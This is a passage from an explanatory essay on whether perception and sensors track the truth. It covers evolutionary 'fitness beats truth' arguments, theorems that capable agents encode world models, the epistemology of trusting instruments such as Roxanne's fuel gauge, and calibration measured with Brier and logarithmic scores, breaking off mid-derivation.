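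If the robot's whole map were shifted 10 centimetres to the left and everyone who gave it instructions used the same map, the error would cancel out in every possible task. It would then be better to say that the robot uses different coordinates than that it is mistaken. The pragmatic standard is therefore much more plausible when it requires success across many tasks.

### Does fitness beat truth?

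The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that because natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, it should favour senses that guide useful behaviour over senses that show the world as it is. They compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help people work but look nothing like the circuits underneath.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues support this with a theorem about two strategies in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. An animal receives a sensory signal from each of several options and has to choose one option. Under the *Truth* strategy, it works out the most probable state of the world for each signal and chooses the option whose most probable state has the highest fitness payoff. Under the *Fitness-only* strategy, it averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced each signal, weighted by probability, and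 chooses the option with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two signals:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 | Fitness payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, food that gives signal 1 is rich with probability 1/13, fair with 9/13 and poor with 3/13, so its average payoff is (20 + 36 + 9) / 13 = 5. For signal 2, the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the average is 4 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 6.6. The Truth animal treats signal 1 as fair food and signal 2 as poor food, so it chooses signal 1 and averages 5, while the Fitness-only animal chooses signal 2 and averages 6.6.

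According to the theorem, if an animal has n possible percepts, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3) / (n − 1), taken over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. This bound is 1/3 for four percepts and about 0.98 for a hundred. For two or three percepts, the bound is zero or negative, so it is uninformative. The proof requires the two strategies to prefer different options, and Prakash and colleagues estimate how often they do by counting the ways of pairing options. This treats the two preferences as unrelated, which is doubtful because both depend on the same payoffs. They also allow payoffs to change by any amount from one state of the world to the next.

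Even if the bound is right, the theorem doesn't show that animals do better by knowing less about the world. Both animals start from the same correct probabilities for the three foods. The Truth animal loses because it then discards all but the most probable food and acts on that guess without considering how likely it is to be right. The Fitness-only animal keeps the 1-in-5 chance of rich food, which contributes 4 of the 6.6 points. A forecaster who reported "20% rich, 20% fair, 60% poor" would also be aiming at the truth and could make the better choice.

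Hoffman's side could reply that an animal doesn't need to calculate anything, since evolution could give it a liking for signal 2. That would work while the payoffs stay the same. But if the animal fell ill and rich food became worthless to it, the average payoff would fall to 45/13, or about 3.5, for signal 1 and to 2.6 for signal 2. Signal 1 would then be better, but an animal with only a fixed liking for signal 2 would keep choosing signal 2. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. But the theorem covers them only if the Fitness-only animal can recalculate its averages, and it needs the probabilities of the foods themselves to do that.

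According to the published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, if perception is inference about an objective world, a strategy that skips estimating the world's state does better than one that estimates it. The theorem is meant to discredit the premise that perception is this kind of inference. But the example gives little reason to drop that premise, because the winning strategy makes more use of the inference than the losing one.

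### One sense, many goals

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when goals change. In its example, a frog lays eggs in pools that are neither too fresh nor too salty. If the frog only needed to lay eggs, a sense that registered water as "good" or "bad" for eggs would be enough. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water. That sense could not distinguish very fresh pools from very salty ones, because both would register as "bad".

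Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each simulated animal saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green, and its offspring inherited the colour scheme with occasional mutations. The animals knew which payoffs applied in each round but could not change their colour scheme to suit them. A scheme counted as truthful if it preserved order, with every red quantity smaller than every green one, or the reverse. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks.

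A truthful scheme was the most common at the end of 8% of simulations with one task, 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The variety of tasks also mattered. In a second set of simulations with only two tasks, a truthful scheme was the most common at the end of 91% of runs when the payoff curves overlapped by about half, and of all runs when they overlapped by about a tenth.

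"Truthful" is a modest standard here, since the typical winner only divided the quantities into the lowest five and the highest six. The animal could tell whether there was a lot or a little, but not how much. Berke and colleagues also assume that similar quantities have similar payoffs and that the perceptual system cannot change with the animal's goals. Psychologists dispute the second assumption for humans. Berke and colleagues accept that a dung beetle with a single use for its ball of dung might do well with only an interface. Mark and colleagues (2010), in early simulations from Hoffman's group, had already classed truthful strategies as a subset of interface strategies, so the two sides partly agree.

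### Two tasks and one bit

A small example shows why a second goal makes such a difference. A quantity takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and a sensor can send one bit about it. The system should act only at 2 and 3 in task A, and only at 3 and 4 in task B.

| What the bit separates | Right decisions in task A | Right decisions in task B |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} from {1, 4} | 100% | 50% |
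| {1, 2} from {3, 4} | 50% | 100% |
| {1, 3} from {2, 4} | 50% | 50% |
| {3} from {1, 2, 4} | 75% | 75% |

The first bit is perfect for task A but no better than chance for task B, because each group contains one value that requires action and one that doesn't. The second bit is perfect for task B and no better than chance for task A. The fourth is a compromise, but its average is no better. No single bit gets more than 75% of decisions right across both tasks.

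To do both tasks perfectly, the system needs the first two bits, which together determine the exact value. The value is 1 if neither A nor B calls for action, 2 if only A does, 3 if both do, and 4 if only B does. A designer who cared only about performance, not truth, would still end up with a sensor that reports the exact value.

A system can avoid this if its sensor has advance information about the task. The sensor can then send only the bit needed for that task, and the system can succeed every time without ever determining the value. Berke and colleagues rule this out by keeping each animal's colour scheme fixed. Many engineered sensors are also fixed across tasks. For example, a wind gauge sends the same number to a harbour master and a wind turbine operator.

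Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, turns the example into a general rule. For any two states of the world, the rule averages the squared difference between their payoffs over all the tasks, counting frequent tasks more heavily. A perceptual system can treat the two states as one without loss if, and only if, the average is zero. In the example, if the payoff is 1 for values that call for action and 0 for the others, and both tasks are equally common, the average is 1 for the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} and 1/2 for every other pair, so all four values must stay distinct. The bit that separates {1, 3} from {2, 4} is useless for both tasks because it merges the pairs that differ most.

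Dalla Riva calls the result *ecological veridicality*. Selection preserves the distinctions that an animal's tasks require, provided the animal has enough percepts for them. With one task, this gives the interface that Hoffman describes, and with many varied tasks it approaches the truthful perception that Berke and colleagues found. But the labels remain arbitrary. A system with both bits can tell the four values apart, but tasks A and B don't require it to represent 2 as lying between 1 and 3.

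Dalla Riva also recalls an earlier objection to Hoffman from the vision scientist Barton Anderson. If an animal's senses register only how good its condition is, the animal can tell that something is wrong but not in which direction to correct it. Similarly, a thermostat that registered only "uncomfortable" would have no basis for choosing between heating and cooling.

### From broad competence to a model of the world

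The two bits are a small case of a much more general result. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes good decisions under many distribution shifts, meaning changes from the conditions in which it learned, an observer could work out a causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

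The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision switches. At the station where one day in ten is calm, suppose an agent with no reading must bet on "calm" or "windy". An experimenter announces that a windbreak will make the station calm with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will be unaffected. The chance of calm is then q + (1 − q) × 0.1. The best policy is to bet on "windy" until this chance passes one half, at q = 4/9. An observer who sees the agent switch there can solve for the 0.1, although the agent never stated a probability. If the agent switched at q = 0.40 instead, it would be acting as though the chance of calm without the windbreak were 0.17.

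The theorem requires the agent to do well after every local change to every variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such changes. The agent's decisions must not affect the environment, so the result covers forecasting and diagnosis but not driving, though Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended. The experimenter also tells the agent what has changed. Under these conditions, except in some finely tuned cases, optimal decisions determine the exact causal model of everything that influences the agent's payoff. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an approximately correct model is enough for nearly optimal decisions.

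Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the changes in conditions and look at agents that act on their surroundings over many steps. They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. The agent observes the state completely and does not randomize. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. Its behaviour then determines the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

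√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An observer extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot can meet its goal either by pressing the left button and then having a stiff lever move on at most 30 of 100 pulls, or by pressing the right button and then having it move on more than 30. Its first press shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The observer repeats this with other thresholds to find where the robot's choice switches, which gives an estimate of how often the lever moves.

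Richens and colleagues also prove that no such estimate is possible for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal one. This fits the harbour case, where success at a narrow enough job requires no knowledge of the wind.

The bound is weak for rare events. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error bound on a probability of 0.1 is 0.045. But for a probability of 0.01, the figure used earlier for a jammed gauge, the error bound is 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. Such an agent could be highly competent and still act as though the event never happened. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 for that event would require goals about 22,000 subgoals deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited goals need not learn unlikely transitions, and instrument failures are often unlikely.

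The word "contain" in their title also has a weaker meaning than it may seem to. They show that the agent's complete pattern of behaviour carries the same information as a model. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, though nothing in it would have to count as a belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

### When the agent sees only readings

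For sensors, the most important assumption is full observation, because a system that observes the whole state of the world does not need to infer the wind from a gauge. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, criticizes the 2025 theorem for relying on this assumption and on agents that never randomize. He extends the theorem to agents that randomize, as long as δ is below 1/2, but the estimate is less accurate. He also notes that the number of goals at which the agent must succeed grows doubly exponentially with depth, and he reduces this to exponential growth. Richens and colleagues had noted that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals.

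*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces success on every goal with good average performance and treats predictions as bets between two outcomes. If the likelier outcome has probability 0.9, an agent that bets on the wrong one with probability w loses about 0.89w of the best possible success rate. If the likelier outcome has probability 0.55, the agent loses only about 0.18w. An average loss of 5% therefore permits wrong bets about 6% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. Success constrains a system's beliefs less as the chances approach even. Revealing a confidence of 0.55 takes a range of decisions with different stakes, and the statistical rules that score probabilities can be understood as averages over such decisions.

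According to Nayebi, Cifuentes's extension still uses fully observed goals, so the true state of the world determines whether the agent has succeeded. He argues that when agents see only part of the world, different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth, so good performance does not show which process is the real one. He can prove, however, that a successful agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions about future observations.

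Much therefore depends on who or what decides whether an action succeeded. Friedl and colleagues suppose that someone checks their weather reporter's answers against a different station, so the reporter cannot do well by repeating "no wind" from a jammed anemometer. If the jammed anemometer also supplied the check, copying it would succeed every day, just as copying faulty labels does.

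## What justifies trust in a sensor?

Checking a gauge's readings against the gauge itself gives no reason to trust it, because the readings will always pass. A forecaster who relies on a well-kept gauge that jammed an hour ago can have a justified belief that is false, and a lucky guess about the wind can be true without being justified. Philosophers disagree about whether someone needs a reason to think a sensor is reliable to be justified in trusting it, or whether it is enough that the sensor is reliable.

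### Being reliable and having reason to think so

In 1973, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alvin Goldman applied the idea to justification in a 1979 paper that the encyclopedia's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls a turning point. On the resulting view, *process reliabilism*, as Briesen states it in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, a belief is justified if and only if it results from a highly reliable process and the believer has no *defeaters* for it. A defeater is a reason to give up the belief or to doubt its source, such as a note in the station's log that the gauge has iced over. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a common account on which a defeater can either weaken a belief's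 justification or cancel it.

Suppose two stations run the same program and receive the same readings of zero, but one station's wind gauge works and the other's has jammed. If the process that matters for justification is reading that particular gauge, only the program with the working gauge has a justified belief that the air is calm, even though neither program can detect whether its own gauge works.

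The rival view requires the believer to have a reason to think a source is reliable before trusting it. Stewart Cohen stated a version for knowledge in 2002, on which a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, defends a similar principle for justification. Someone who uses a gauge as a guide to the truth, but has no reason to believe it is one, is doing something their own view of the gauge doesn't support.

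This requirement may lead to a regress. A reason to trust the gauge would normally come from other observations, and we would then need reasons to trust the eyes or instruments used to make them. Altschul (2012) also objects that the requirement over-intellectualizes knowledge. A toddler can know there is a dog in the room without any evidence about her own eyesight. This objection has less force for a machine, because an engineer can give it a figure for how often its sensor fails. But Altschul thinks reliabilists avoid over-intellectualizing only by approving a kind of reasoning that looks plainly bad.

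### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel described that reasoning in 2000. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to believe that it is reliable or that it isn't, and no other information about the fuel. One morning she looks at the gauge and reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So today the gauge's reading matches the tank.

The next day the gauge reads "¼", and she concludes that the tank is a quarter full and that the gauge is right again. After ten days she has recorded ten correct readings out of ten, and she infers that the gauge is reliable without ever having checked the tank with a dipstick.

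Each step seems to meet the reliabilist's conditions. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, which justifies her belief about what the gauge reads. The gauge is reliable, which justifies her belief about the tank. The third belief follows logically from the first two, and generalizing from a long record is usually reliable. She has no defeaters. Reliabilism therefore appears to imply that she can justify her trust in the gauge just by looking at it repeatedly. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping* and the problem it raises the problem of *easy knowledge*.

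Rejecting only the generalization from ten days to all days would not help. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne knows from the start that her gauge is either reliable or "anti-reliable", meaning that it never matches the tank. She can then deduce from a single supposed match that the gauge is reliable.

*Evidentialist* theories, on which justification depends on a person's evidence, can have the same problem as reliabilism. Some of them hold that a card's looking red is enough reason to believe that it is red, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his colour vision on this basis. A helper holds up a series of cards. The first looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his colour vision worked, and he does the same with the rest. The test would go just as well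 if red things always looked green to him. Cohen argues that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable.

### What ten readings are worth

Probabilities make Roxanne's mistake easier to see. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that the gauge is reliable, meaning always right. An unreliable gauge shows one of four levels at random. Titelbaum adds a brother who drives or partly refills the car every day, so the pattern of readings doesn't reveal whether the gauge works. Assume he leaves the tank at each of the four levels equally often.

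Before Roxanne looks, the probability that today's reading will be right is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925

The gauge then shows "full". A reliable gauge and a broken one were equally likely to show this, so her confidence that the gauge is reliable stays at 0.9. Ten days of readings don't change it either. She should now be 92.5% confident that the tank is full, and equally confident that the reading matches the tank. She could have given the second figure before looking.

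Checking the gauge against a dipstick would change the program's confidence that the gauge is reliable. A reliable gauge always matches the dipstick, while a broken one matches only one time in four, so each match multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by four. Three matches raise those odds from 9:1 to 576:1, a confidence of 0.998, and one mismatch would rule out a reliable gauge. If the program used its own fuel estimate, which comes from the gauge, in place of the dipstick, ten readings would raise the odds to more than nine million to one without providing any evidence about the gauge's reliability.

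Cohen reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. Someone who is entitled to infer that a card is red from its looking red can, before seeing the card, suppose that it looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. The same goes for every other colour. Looking at the card reveals its colour, but nothing new about whether apparent colours match real ones. Cohen therefore now thinks that no step in the reasoning is fallacious. The reasoning is useless because any support it gives for trusting colour vision was already available before it began.

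Cohen admits it is surprising that anyone could have a reason to trust their colour vision before making any observations. The equivalent assumption in a machine is less mysterious, because someone chose the 0.9, and the designer should be able to say where it came from, such as the manufacturer's failure records. A reliabilist can add that the number is only as trustworthy as the process that produced it.

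### Checking a sensor against its own estimate

Engineered systems can make Roxanne's mistake less obviously. Take the earlier wind estimate of 10.4 metres per second, which combined a station's reading of 11 with a computer model's 8. Suppose a monitoring routine checks the station's gauge against the combined value. It finds a difference of only 0.6, well within the gauge's typical error of 1. But the gauge supplied four-fifths of the weight in that value, and it differs from the computer model by 3. If the gauge has weight w in the estimate, then

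reading − estimate = (1 − w) × (reading − other evidence)

When w is 1, the difference is always zero, and the routine follows the same reasoning as Roxanne. When w is 0.8, the difference is only a fifth of the gap between the gauge and the model, so an alarm set at 1 metre per second would sound only if the two differed by more than 5 metres per second. An engineer who knows the weight can correct for this, but the computer model is still the only check on the gauge. That check is not fully independent if the model's forecast started from yesterday's readings of the same gauge.

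Titelbaum argues that Roxanne is running a *no-lose investigation*. She starts with no justification for the claim that her gauge is reliable. She can know in advance that her investigation won't justify denying the claim and, if bootstrapping works, that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one and convincing false stories if he isn't. Even if all the stories are true, the king has learned nothing by ordering them. Before running a validation routine, an engineer can likewise check whether any readings would make it reject the sensor, since a routine that would accept the sensor whatever the readings doesn't test it.

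Some circular-looking methods pass this test. Regnault also judged thermometers by comparing them with other thermometers, but his comparisons could count against an instrument, and they did count against mercury. The anemometer program could detect a possible jam from the gauge's own zero readings. Cohen grants that his colour test would provide a little evidence if the colours stayed stable when they might have flickered. In *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), Douven and Kelp argue that philosophers should restrict this kind of reasoning instead of banning it.

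Hilary Kornblith defended reliabilism in 2009 by evaluating the whole procedure of testing a device against its own outputs. Weatherson (2009), in *A Reductio for Reliabilism*, explains the defence with two devices, one accurate and one faulty. A person who tests each device this way 26 times will conclude that both were accurate every time. The procedure is unreliable because it gives the same verdict on good and bad devices, so by the reliabilist's own standard it justifies neither conclusion. Briesen defends a similar reply. Engineers could check a validation routine for the same fault by feeding it recordings from sensors they know to be faulty and counting how many it passes.

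Weatherson replies that one belief can result from two processes at once. The conclusion about the accurate device comes from both a long, unreliable process of testing the device against itself and a short, reliable process of deducing consequences from already justified beliefs. If every reliable process justifies a belief and every unreliable one prevents justification, the belief is both justified and unjustified. Weatherson notes that reliabilists can avoid this contradiction by also requiring evidence, as Goldman later did. The objection is serious for simple reliabilism, but it gives an engineer no reason to keep a routine that passes every broken sensor.

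### Where the reasoning should stop

Vogel and Jonathan Weisberg have each proposed a rule against bootstrapping. Vogel's rule is that applying a method cannot justify believing that the method is reliable. Weisberg's "No Feedback" rule is, roughly, that if premises don't support a conclusion by themselves, reasoning from them through an intermediate step doesn't make them support it. Roxanne's readings alone are no evidence that her gauge is reliable, so the fuel levels she infers from them are no evidence either. The monitoring routine has the same problem when w is 1.

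Cohen objects that such rules conflict with *closure*, the principle that justification extends to whatever obviously follows from justified beliefs. If Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, it would be odd to deny that she is justified in believing that the two match. Barnett accepts this but thinks Roxanne's mistake comes earlier, when she concludes that the tank is full. In Barnett's view, she was never entitled to rely on an unverified gauge for anything, including judgments about its own reliability.

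Barnett's other example is Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, hears "yes" and believes it, although a knave would have given the same answer. A status light controlled by the sensor it reports on has the same weakness if a fault can spoil the readings and still leave the light green. If Barnett is right, only deleting the self-check is not enough, because the program would still be using readings it has no reason to trust.

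Trust in a sensor needs a reason, and the usual advice is to test one method against another, as a dipstick tests a gauge. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, points out that a second thermometer can check the first, but if those are the only two available, nobody can check whether both are wrong without relying on one of them. He concludes that we must accept easy knowledge, give up closure or become sceptics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* also finds no completely satisfactory solution.

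Melchior's three options seem less stark when beliefs come in degrees. In the arithmetic above, Roxanne is as confident that her gauge matches the tank as she is that the tank is full, so closure creates no problem, and her trust in the gauge doesn't grow. But she needed a starting probability, and to accept this is largely to accept the rival view's demand for a prior reason. That probability still has to be justified, and separate sensors can help only if they are unlikely to share an error.

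### Reliable as what?

A sensor has no single reliability. Suppose a certain model of car camera, with its software, reports "road clear" correctly 99% of the time in dry weather and 85% of the time in rain, and that one report in ten comes in rain. One particular camera has a scratched lens and is right only 70% of the time in rain. A single report from that camera on a wet evening belongs to several classes:

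| Class of reports | Share that are correct |
|---|---|
| This model of camera, in all weather | 97.6% |
| This model of camera, in rain | 85% |
| This particular camera, in rain | 70% |
| This report alone | 0% or 100% |

Reliabilists have to say which of these figures determines whether the belief is justified. This is the *generality problem*, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. Briesen retells their example of Smith, who looks through a closed window and sees a maple tree. Her process is very reliable if it is described as recognizing a maple from a clear view of its leaves, but very unreliable if it is described as identifying trees behind solid obstructions. Briesen says that an acceptable solution must choose the type of process in a principled way and agree with our considered judgements about who is justified. In *The Temporal Generality Problem*, Weatherson discusses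 the similar question of whether Roxanne's process begins with today's glance at the gauge or began ten days ago.

A class of reports can be too narrow or too broad. The narrowest contains one report, so its success rate shows only whether that report was correct. The broadest combines reports from all weather, even when the car's wipers are running. Some epistemologists choose the class by the evidence the believer relies on. On this view, if the software receives a signal that it is raining, it should use a figure for rain. If it has no way to tell, 97.6% may be a reasonable confidence even in a downpour. This seems the best approach for machines, although small samples can make the figures imprecise. With only 20 reports from the scratched camera in rain, a measured success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Statisticians face a related choice when they check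 calibration within groups of cases.

A car may have a rain sensor that its camera software never uses. The standard reliabilist account of defeaters covers such cases. As Beddor describes it in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat* (2015), whether a belief is defeated depends on whether the believer had another reliable process available that would have led them not to hold the belief. Beddor argues that this account has counterexamples. Even if it had none, a designer would have to decide what "available" means. A rain sensor on the same data bus probably counts, but a public weather service that the car could have contacted is a less clear case.

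### When a person relies on the machine

The forecaster who reads a program's report has a similar problem, but depends on the program as well as the sensor. Grindrod compared such programs to thermometers, which suggests that people should trust them for the same reasons they trust instruments. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reviews three accounts of why people should trust instruments. Keith Lehrer requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to answer objections, but Freiman objects that Lehrer doesn't say how much the user must know about how it works. Ernest Sosa holds that people can trust their senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting instruments, and that this basis grows with use. Alan Millar gives the example of a fuel gauge. The fuel causes the gauge to read half full, and a driver recognizes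 what the reading indicates, perhaps without knowing anything about the causal chain in between.

Roxanne's case suggests that Sosa's idea that trust grows with use needs qualifying. A track record supports trust only if the user finds out in some other way when the instrument was right. A forecaster who has read a program's reports for ten years without comparing them with the weather has no such track record.

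Freiman thinks none of these accounts suits systems that answer in sentences, because they focus on signs, such as a green light, instead of on what a sentence claims. This matters for sensors because a claim such as "the air is calm" can be false while the display works perfectly. Theories of *testimony*, what people learn from being told, do cover such claims, but Freiman observes that they usually assume a human speaker with a moral character, who can be held responsible for lying. He therefore proposes a third category, *technology-based beliefs*, which focuses on what the sentence claims without treating the machine as a person. This classification is sensible, but a forecaster would still need to know when to accept such beliefs.

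Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what justifies scientists in relying on deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns from examples. Duede thinks a network's success on test examples it did not see in training is not enough. Networks that do equally well on the same test can behave very differently in use, and in some fields extreme cases are common enough that a test set will miss many kinds of them. Scientists usually cannot tell from a network's internal numbers which cases it will get wrong.

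Duede also rejects the comparison between deep learning and instruments. A mercury thermometer works through a regular physical process, and a computer simulation follows a procedure that scientists derived from theory. Scientists have no comparable understanding of how a trained network gets from input to output. Duede argues that their relation to the network's processing also differs from their relation to another expert's reasoning. He concludes that trust in deep learning can be justified, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to describe.

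The contrast between neural networks and instruments seems too sharp. Regnault relied on air thermometers while physicists still disputed what heat was. Duede grants that a network's opacity doesn't matter when people can verify its outputs independently. A driver, for example, can often see whether there is a car ahead. The difficulty is therefore greatest for claims that nobody can check, such as the wind speed at an unvisited point far out at sea.

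Freiman's category and Duede's argument mostly leave out the people who keep a machine working. Goldberg argues in *Epistemically engineered environments* that relying on an instrument can be a way of depending on other people, though it differs from taking a speaker's word. Users are entitled to expect designers and manufacturers to make instruments reliable and their readings interpretable, and sometimes to expect maintenance too. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Philosophers usually say this person has a justified true belief but not knowledge. Goldberg replies that if people can rightly expect somebody to check the clock, and nobody has, the belief may not be justified.

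This view distinguishes anemometer cases that simple reliabilism might treat alike. If technicians inspect the gauge every month and it jammed yesterday, everyone has done what the forecaster could expect, and the forecaster's false belief that the air is calm may still be justified. If the weather service promised monthly inspections but has sent nobody for three years, the belief is unjustified, even if the forecaster doesn't know the inspections stopped. This is harsh on the forecaster, but it correctly directs attention to the people who could have fixed the gauge.

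Goldberg adds that knowing about such practices can give users a reason to believe that an instrument is reliable. Most drivers have such a reason, because they know that manufacturers test fuel gauges and that customers complain about bad ones. Vogel's story depends on Roxanne not having one.

Goldberg considers the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island partly a failure of interpretability, because operators could reasonably have expected it to show the valve's position. More tests of the bulb and its wiring would not have fixed that. Goldberg also says that users may expect to be told about changes that affect how they should use an instrument. If a carmaker replaces the software behind the "road clear" report overnight, a driver's experience with the old version may no longer be a good reason to trust the report, and a driver who isn't told about the change has no way to know that.

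## When is confidence well calibrated, and is that enough?

A forecaster who does compare a program's reports with the weather can find out whether to take its confidence at face value. Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A system's confidence in events of this kind is calibrated if, for every value p that it reports,

P(Y = 1 | confidence = p) = p

In practice the forecaster has only a limited record, and usually has to pool similar reports, such as all those between 25% and 35%.

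A program can be perfectly calibrated without any information about a particular day. At the station where one day in ten is calm, a program with no working instruments can achieve this by reporting 0.1 every morning. Suppose another program has a barometer, the pressure is high on one day in five, half of the high-pressure days are calm, and no other days are. This program reports 0.5 when the pressure is high and 0 when it isn't. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its reports are far more useful to anyone planning a day's work.

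The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, shows the difference. It is the average of (p − Y)², so lower is better. The program without instruments is off by 0.9 on calm days and by 0.1 on windy ones, so its score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The barometer program is off by 0.5 on every high-pressure day and exactly right on the others, so its score is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

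### Proper scoring rules

A system can also improve its calibration by misreporting. Suppose a program has reported 80% a hundred times and the event has happened ninety times. It can bring that rate down to about 80% by also reporting 80% for twelve or thirteen events that it is sure will not happen. But each of these reports adds a Brier penalty of 0.64, where a report of 0% would have added none.

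The Brier score discourages this because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a system gets the best score it can expect by reporting the probability it really holds. If the system's own probability is q and it reports p, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared difference is smallest when p = q. No other report does as well, so the rule is *strictly* proper. The plain distance between p and Y isn't a proper penalty. If a program gives calm a probability of 0.1, its expected penalty would be 0.18 for reporting 0.1 and 0.10 for reporting 0, so it could lower its expected penalty by overstating its certainty.

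Another strictly proper rule, the *logarithmic score*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. The anemometer program that ruled out jamming was certain of calm at 1,099 stations on the third day, and wrong at 900 of them. Its Brier score on those stations is 0.82, but its logarithmic score is infinite. The program that allowed for jamming has a Brier score of 0.15 and a logarithmic score of 0.47.

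Neither rule can correct for an inaccurate record of outcomes. If the evaluator takes outcomes from a jammed wind gauge, both rules reward a system for predicting the gauge's reading instead of the actual wind.

### The three parts of the Brier score

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the Brier score into parts. Sort the cases by the confidence the system reported. Let f_k be the share of cases in which it reported p_k, o_k the frequency of the event in those cases, and ō the frequency of the event overall. Then

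Brier score = Σ f_k (p_k − o_k)² − Σ f_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum, *reliability*, measures departures from calibration, so lower is better despite its name. The second, *resolution*, measures how well the reports separate cases where the event is common from cases where it is rare. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the event and is 0.09 for calm at this station.

Two more programs show how the parts behave. One has the same barometer but overconfidently reports 0.9 on high-pressure days. The other has a wind gauge that never fails.

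| Program | Reports for calm | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruments | 0.1 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Barometer | 0.5 at high pressure, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Overconfident barometer | 0.9 at high pressure, otherwise 0 | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.082 |
| Perfect wind gauge | 1 on calm days, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The overconfident program is badly calibrated but still scores better than the perfectly calibrated program without instruments. It is also easy to repair. Someone with a record of past days can see that its 0.9 should be 0.5 and replace one number with the other, much as a technician corrects a gauge that reads 2 metres per second too low. Replacing numbers can't improve the program without instruments, because it reports the same number every day.

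Brier scores from different places are hard to compare, because the uncertainty term differs from place to place. In a harbour where only one day in a hundred is calm, a program can report a 0.01 probability of calm every day and score 0.0099, without using any information about the particular day. That score is five times better than the barometer program's score at its station.

### From costs to the Brier score

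Squared error has a meaning in terms of decisions. Suppose a crane crew can fit a turbine blade only in calm air. Sending the crew out on a windy day is a false alarm and costs c, while keeping it at home on a calm day is a miss and costs 1 − c. We can scale the two costs to add up to 1 because only their ratio affects the choice. If a wasted trip costs £6,000 and a lost calm day £4,000, c is 0.6.

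With confidence p in calm, going out has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and staying at home has an expected cost of p(1 − c). Going out is cheaper when

(1 − p)c < p(1 − c)

which simplifies to c < p. The crew should go when its confidence in calm exceeds c.

Now suppose that nobody knows the costs in advance, and every c from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On a windy day, a crew with confidence p goes out whenever c is below p, and pays c. Its average cost is

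∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

On a calm day it stays at home whenever c is above p, and pays 1 − c, so its average cost is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

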